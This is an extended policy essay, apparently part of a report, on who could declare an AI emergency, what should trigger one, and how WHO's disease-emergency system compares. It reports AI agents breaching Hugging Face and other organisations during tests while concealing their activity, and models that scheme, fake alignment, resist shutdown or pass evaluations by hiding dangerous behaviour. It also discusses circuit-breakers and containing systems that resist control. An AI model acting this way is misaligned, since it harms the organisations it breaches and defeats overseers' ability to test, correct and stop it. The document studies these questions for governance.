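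These replies are convincing for vague hazards and slow harms, but much less so for stolen model weights. A theft can be as clear-cut an event as a death, thefts are rare enough that every one can be reported, and waiting until people are harmed gives the thief time to copy the weights.

### Harm, dangerous events and capabilities

Confirmed harm is the hardest evidence to dispute, but it arrives last, and people may still disagree about whether AI caused it. In the ricin case, the suspect was a doctor who already knew about poisons, so even a full record of his chats might not have shown whether an AI system had made a difference.

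A dangerous event, such as the theft of an AI model's weights, gives earlier warning and has a date and a place, but it is uncertain whether harm will follow. WHO's Director-General faces similar uncertainty when two unconnected Ebola patients turn up in a capital city, and the threshold formula applies to both cases in the same way.

A capability threshold can give a warning before any harm occurs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had already taken precautions on weaker evidence. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk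 in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

The finding was a good reason for stricter security, but it would have been a poor reason to declare an emergency. It described what Astra could do and did not require that anyone had misused it. A declaration would also have had no obvious end, because the capability remains as long as the model exists, and other companies are likely to build models that share it. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had met it. The company began releasing Astra two days after the announcement and limited who could use its full cyber capabilities. Those limits make misuse by customers less likely, but they would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

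Capability findings are more useful for deciding how much evidence to require when something does happen. In the earlier invented example, a missed emergency did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, so a probability of about 5% justified a declaration. If a more capable model raised that ratio to 100, about 1% would be enough. So a suspected theft of Astra's weights should count for more than the same suspicion about a weak model. Criterion 3 similarly covers only models whose theft would significantly increase the risk of misuse.

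### Where the comparison with disease works and where it fails

The best part of WHO's system to copy is its list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report. Such a list works when a single case is dangerous and officials can recognise it without a long assessment. The theft of an AI model's weights fits both conditions fairly well. "Expert-level" help with a weapon is harder to recognise, because someone has to judge how useful the help was. An AI list would also need regular review, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, because AI capabilities change much faster than the diseases on WHO's list.

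But a case of smallpox triggers only a notification, while criterion 3 directly triggers an international response, so the disease list is a good precedent for automatic reports but not for automatic escalation.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker, partly because AI developers hold so much of the evidence. WHO can learn of an outbreak from doctors, journalists or neighbouring countries, but often only the developer can see that a model has helped an attacker. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic built the model, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify the main claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce SB 53.

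But developers do not see everything. Security researchers found the Moltbook database and got into it in under three minutes. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaign. Three of its four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, so better reporting by companies would not have caught them.

Baselines are also missing. A hospital can spot an unusual cluster of pneumonia because it knows how many cases to expect in winter. OpenAI and Anthropic have published only occasional figures on psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. That rate cannot be combined with OpenAI's 0.07% to establish what is normal, because the two companies measured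 different things. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so a rise in reports may partly reflect what journalists choose to cover.

Unlike a virus, an AI system may also change its behaviour because it is being tested. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which models schemed against their developers, pretended to share their goals or resisted shutdown. Passing a test can therefore be much weaker grounds for calling off an alarm than failing is for raising one. Suppose there is a 17% chance that a model is dangerous, every safe model passes a test, and a dangerous one hides its behaviour well enough to pass nine times out of ten. A pass then lowers the probability of danger only to about 16%, while a failure proves that the model is dangerous.

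The reporting laws in California and New York do not count deception as a critical safety incident if it occurs during a test for deception, presumably so that companies will keep running such tests. But a company could then see its model deceive testers repeatedly without having to report it under either law.

The biggest difference between AI incidents and disease outbreaks may be speed. Ebola cases in West Africa took weeks to double, and even coronavirus cases took about four days. If an AI incident doubled in size every day, it would grow eightfold within New York's 72-hour deadline and more than 30,000-fold within California's 15 days. A developer may also be slow to understand what has happened. An attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, ended in July 2026, and OpenAI found out a week later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

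Gruetzemacher expects that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide what to do. For accidental ones, such as automated systems driving each other out of control, he proposes "circuit-breakers" that act automatically, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. The smallest would isolate or switch off a single system, while larger ones could disconnect parts of a country's network. If an AI system deliberately resists control, he wants people to authorise each step, because the system may adapt to the response.

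Automatic shutdown would solve the problem of speed only if engineers knew in advance what should trigger it. Action levels for nuclear plants took decades to develop, and some still proved impossible to measure in time. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so it does not specify which readings should trip a circuit-breaker. A false alarm that isolates one system would do little harm, but one that disconnects a national network could cut off hospitals and payments, so tripping the larger breakers should require much stronger evidence.

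## Who could declare an AI emergency

No treaty gives anyone the power to declare an AI emergency. Some officials can already take steps that a declaration might call for, and in November 2026 California's government and members of Congress proposed further powers. The new powers would let an official order a company to stop a model, whereas WHO's Director-General warns and advises governments.

### Who finds out first

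The victim of an AI incident may know about it before the developer does. AI agents built with OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to conceal their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published detailed findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

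A shorter reporting deadline would not have closed this gap. Experts advising California want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If a 48-hour deadline had run from the day OpenAI discovered its role, the report would have been due on 22 July, six days after Hugging Face went public. For US nuclear plants, by contrast, the deadline runs from when the information is available.

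At Anthropic, the gap between event and disclosure was longer. Anadolu Agency reported that the company announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. The right remedy for such a delay depends on when the company noticed. A stricter deadline is needed if a company knows and keeps quiet, but if it has not noticed, it needs better monitoring or someone outside who can connect the reports.

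VOA reports that Australia's government said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government in that position can warn the public without waiting for the developer, but its warning can't fully substitute for the developer's because it sees only its own part of the event.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggested several ways for the US government to hear about problems sooner. It could regularly interview employees of AI companies, run a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and station auditors inside the companies, as the NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In one of their scenarios, worried employees see the danger coming but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The California experts want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former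 employees, which would help with the same problem.

### The developer

A developer can stop its own models without anyone's permission. It has the logs, the engineers and the controls, so it can usually act faster than anyone else once it knows about a problem. The California plan reflects this by making the developer responsible for containing a fault first. The state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

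Developers have also shown some willingness to slow down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Phillips 2026, in *Call Me A Radical*). It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. But the company chose these precautions in advance, and it is much harder to respond to a few unclear reports by shutting down a product that customers are using.

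Stopping hurts the company that does it and may help its rivals. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders wrote that shared safety standards were needed to avoid putting more cautious companies at a competitive disadvantage. The next day, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled a new open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Wasil and colleagues describe a developer that knows its safeguards may be inadequate but uses its new system anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will build something similar.

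A developer in this position has much the same incentives as Guinea's government had over Ebola in 2014. That is a strong reason not to let the developer alone decide whether an emergency exists. It is a much weaker reason to remove the developer's duty to act first, since a company can shut down a faulty system early without having to persuade anyone else that there is an emergency.

### Presidents, governors and ministries

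On 2 December 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause on advanced AI. His statement had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

Even a presidential declaration would not by itself switch off a model. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must say which other laws he is relying on, and Congress wrote none of the obvious ones for AI. A memo by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, examines the main candidates:

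- The Defense Production Act, from the Korean War, lets the president collect information from companies and make them put government contracts first.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in response to a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it fits poorly if an American company's model goes wrong at home.
- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 gives him emergency powers over communications, but LawAI considers it less promising.

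The Defense Production Act is the most flexible of these. President Joe Biden's administration used it to order AI companies to report the results of safety tests, until Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. LawAI thinks a president could in theory also use the Act to order a company to prioritise work other than a dangerous model, though that would be unprecedented. During COVID-19 the government used the Act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to stop anyone from making something, and it has not used the Act's power to allocate materials and facilities since the Cold War. When LawAI wrote, Congress had renewed the Act only until September 2025, so a president could rely on it after that only if Congress renewed it again.

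State governors may have broader powers than the president in some respects. According to *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, many state laws count any "man-made" event that threatens life or property as a disaster, and a declaration can let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

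California's government has recommended a power designed for AI that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to prepare for one, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Legislature would have to pass this into law first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation from January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

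Three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The main criticism in Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, is that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough. The definition of a PHEIC has the same weakness, but misjudging an "extraordinary event" has milder consequences because the resulting advice is not binding on governments. An official who misjudges a "serious and immediate danger" could close down a service that millions of people use.

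China already includes AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's emergency law divides a response into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophes are underdeveloped.

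The best reason to let a national executive declare an AI emergency is that some measures are too drastic for anyone else to order. The most extreme responses that Gruetzemacher considers would cut off power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects. He also mentions a RAND analysis of global options that included shutting down the internet. No company or technical agency would have the authority to order such measures, and voters should be able to hold whoever orders them responsible.

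Other RAND researchers have focused on what must be in place before such a decision. According to Gruetzemacher, Somani and colleagues (2025) emphasise organisations' readiness and coordination, and Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) outline the institutions that planning requires.

Governments also have economic and political interests in AI. In November Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it needed careful watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president who wants his country to lead in AI may be slow to declare one of its products dangerous, just as Chinese officials were slow to warn the public about the coronavirus in January 2020. Leaders may also act too readily, either against a company they dislike or to look strong. Gavin Newsom, the outgoing governor who published California's plan, is widely expected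 to run for president, according to CalMatters.

### A technical agency

An agency of specialists could judge technical evidence better than a president's office, and it would have less to gain politically from the decision. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments give AI safety and security institutes formal mandates for responding to crises, since most now only advise or monitor risks. It also recommends that governments decide in advance who may act and under what conditions, subject to democratic accountability. Wasil and colleagues proposed a more limited body, an AI Emergency Response Unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. The president would presumably still make the main decisions.

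The European Commission comes closest to having a mandate to declare an AI emergency. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to ask a company to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, whereas WHO's Emergency Committee has no equivalent right to raise an alert.

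These powers suit a dangerous product better than a fast-moving emergency. The Commission would normally gather information, evaluate the model and talk to the company before demanding a recall, and any fine would come long after the event. Recalls apply to models that a company has put on the market, but several of the 2026 incidents began with models that were still being tested.

Most technical agencies elsewhere have neither the power nor the money. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay by Lee and Hedlin published in Spanish in October 2026, puts the annual budget of CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. No US federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force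 was working on ways to report them, but it is not a regulator. In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and there is no specialised central body like CAISSI.

WHO's record suggests that expertise alone would not make an agency bold. Some of WHO's experts raised the alarm over Ebola in 2014, but the organisation depended on governments for access and money. A technical agency could depend on AI companies in the same way. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The California experts suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own, and revoke the licences of auditors who are not independent enough.

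Another option is to give the power to a new commission. The California attorney general's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (February 2026) summarises a proposed ballot initiative that would create one with seven appointed members who have specified expertise. The commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. Seven people are harder to intimidate than one, but they have to meet and agree, and the Emergency Committee's tie in January 2020 shows that a group may fail to do so. Letting one member issue a short first order would avoid most of that risk.

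### An international official or panel

AI models run on servers in many countries, so a national order may not reach every copy. Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS), argues for a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from NUS's Centre for International Law, summarises his proposal. He fears that if a highly capable system escaped control, it would be dangerous for governments and companies to react separately, because the system might reason and plan better than any human team.

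An international official could also make statements that the developer's own government would not welcome and, like WHO's Director-General, might not need that government's consent to declare an emergency. But the legal power to declare is of limited use without data, as WHO's experience with China in January 2020 showed.

An AI equivalent would probably have even less access. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements. In November Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States, which has many of the largest AI companies, has also left WHO, so it seems very unlikely to give a similar organisation power over those companies.

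The US and Chinese governments have agreed to something more modest, a dialogue on advanced AI, which they announced after a summit in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also intend to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described as a plan on 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

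The channel would handle notifications, and neither government would declare anything publicly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Several incidents in 2026 would have met Triolo's threshold, but perhaps none would have met Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report incidents. WHO's notification system similarly depends on national surveillance.

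### Several bodies that can each act alone

If several bodies can each raise the alarm, one cautious official cannot delay it. This is already partly true of AI, since the European Commission, the Chinese government and an American governor could each act without asking the others. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want to preserve this within the United States by letting states adopt stronger protections than the federal ones.

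The disadvantage of letting several bodies declare an emergency is more false alarms. Suppose each of three bodies has a 30% chance of missing a real emergency and a 10% chance of declaring one when it isn't warranted. If they judge independently and any of them can declare, the chance that all three miss a real emergency is 0.3³, or 2.7%, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

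Whether three bodies are better than one depends on how harmful a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. Take an event with a 17% chance of being a real emergency, as in the earlier invented example, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. If a missed emergency is 20 times as harmful, the expected loss is about 1.1 with one body and 0.3 with three. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the expected loss is 0.13 with one body and 0.23 with three. Many bodies should therefore be able to issue a public warning, which does limited harm if it is wrong, but very few should be able to disconnect a national network.

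The calculation also assumes that the three bodies have separate information. Africa CDC and WHO share laboratories, and AI agencies in different countries might similarly rely on the same report from one developer. If they all repeat a mistake in that report, three bodies are hardly better than one. Hotlines, inspectors and reports from victims would therefore improve early warning more than a fourth or fifth official with the power to declare an emergency.

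### Limits on emergency powers

People who fear AI catastrophes and people who fear emergency powers both have reasons to settle the rules in advance, so they can agree on some of them. The Cato Institute accepts that an AI emergency might justify fast action by a governor, but it worries that officials will use emergency powers before there is an emergency and then keep them.

Cato cites two changes to state emergency powers during COVID-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and Cato thinks this timing made the reforms more partisan than they needed to be.

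Cato first proposes an objective trigger, and suggests requiring a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. It does not think public anxiety or a company's internal warning should be enough. It points to a model state law that requires governors to consult the public health authority before declaring a health emergency. An independent finding is a good protection against abuse, but it could take days, and a developer's own logs may be the only early evidence. One solution is to allow a short first order based on the developer's evidence and require an independent finding to extend it.

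Cato also wants a declaration to lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short time, such as 14 days, and wants each renewal to require a new vote and new evidence. A new vote is a stronger check than a renewal by the official who declared the emergency. Expiry dates do little if renewal is routine, as WHO's polio emergency shows. The US emergency over Iran that President Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

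Automatic expiry can be dangerous when an AI system is resisting control, because a legislature that failed to vote in time could end containment by accident. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must neutralise such a system before they relax containment, because it could otherwise resume, for instance from dormant copies on other devices. If the legislature missed the deadline, a court could be allowed to extend the order for a few days, provided the technical agency testified that the threat remained.

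Limits on scope probably matter most. Cato wants legislatures to list the powers officials may use in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws. Under the California plan, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every order afterwards and update its guidance.

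An investigation after every order is better than WHO's usual practice of reviewing mainly the largest and most controversial emergencies. It would be stronger if a body other than the Office of Emergency Services carried it out, since that office helped develop the plan. It should also cover orders that officials considered but decided against. Otherwise officials would face scrutiny only for acting, which would give them another reason to wait.

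### One incident under two designs

This incident and its numbers are invented. A company sells AI agents that manage appointments and records. A hospital discovers that some of these agents have entered its systems without permission. Nobody knows yet that they have entered five organisations in two countries, and that number doubles every 12 hours. The company closes one customer's account and believes it has solved the problem. It keeps the agents running because thousands of other customers rely on them.

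The first design copies WHO. A government assesses the event and notifies an international body, whose head can declare an emergency and recommend measures after hearing from a committee. The second design is a national law that applies when the same AI system has entered two unconnected organisations without permission and its developer cannot show within two hours that the system has stopped. The head of a technical agency must then decide within another two hours whether to order a suspension.

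| Hour | WHO-style committee | Trigger and named official |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital calls the company and a government hotline | The same |
| 4 | A second hospital calls; officials begin an assessment | A second hospital calls; hotline staff connect the reports and contact the company |
| 6 | The assessment continues | The company cannot show that its agents have stopped, which meets the trigger |
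| 8 | The assessment continues | The official suspends the agents for 72 hours but leaves the company's chatbot running |
| 12 | The agents have entered 10 organisations | The agents stop, after entering 10 organisations; the official warns other governments |
| 30 | The government notifies the international body, which asks for details | Independent experts examine the company's logs |
| 54 | The government replies that the company has the event under control | A judge hears the company's challenge and leaves the order in place |
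| 74 | The committee meets online and is divided | The experts confirm that the agents caused the intrusions |
| 80 | The head of the body declares an emergency and recommends a suspension | The first order expires; the official renews it for a week on the experts' finding |
| 84 | The company suspends the agents, after they have entered 640 organisations | The company tests a repair |

This timetable is fairly generous to the committee. The International Health Regulations would allow up to five days for the government's report and the talks that follow it. The company also follows a recommendation it could have ignored.

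If the government had agreed at hour 54 that there was an emergency, the head of the body could have declared one without the committee, as Tedros did over Ebola in May 2026. The agents might then have stopped at hour 60, after entering 160 organisations. Skipping the committee saves a day, but most of the remaining delay comes from the steps before the declaration. A government could also act without waiting for an international body if its own law allowed it.

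The result depends heavily on the speed of the incident. If the number of affected organisations doubled every 20 days, as Ebola cases sometimes did, it would grow by only about 11% in the 72 hours between the two suspensions. A committee's better judgement could easily justify that increase.

The trigger also does worse if the alarm is false. Suppose the two hospitals had the same supplier, which had given the agents permission without telling the hospitals. Under the first design, officials would probably discover this during their assessment and leave the agents running. Under the second, the agents would be off from hour 12 until the experts found the explanation, perhaps at hour 30, and clinics that relied on them would lose most of a day's appointments. The official could limit the damage by exempting customers who had staff watching the agents, but some patients would still miss treatment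 because of an order that turned out to be unnecessary.

Neither design works well if someone has already copied the model to servers abroad. Al Bayan reports that California's plan acknowledges the difficulty of disabling models on independent outside servers. The official in the second design could stop the company's agents at hour 12 but not the copies, which other governments would have to find and shut down. An international body would be more useful at that stage, even if it had played no part in the first order, because it could circulate the evidence and ask every government to act.
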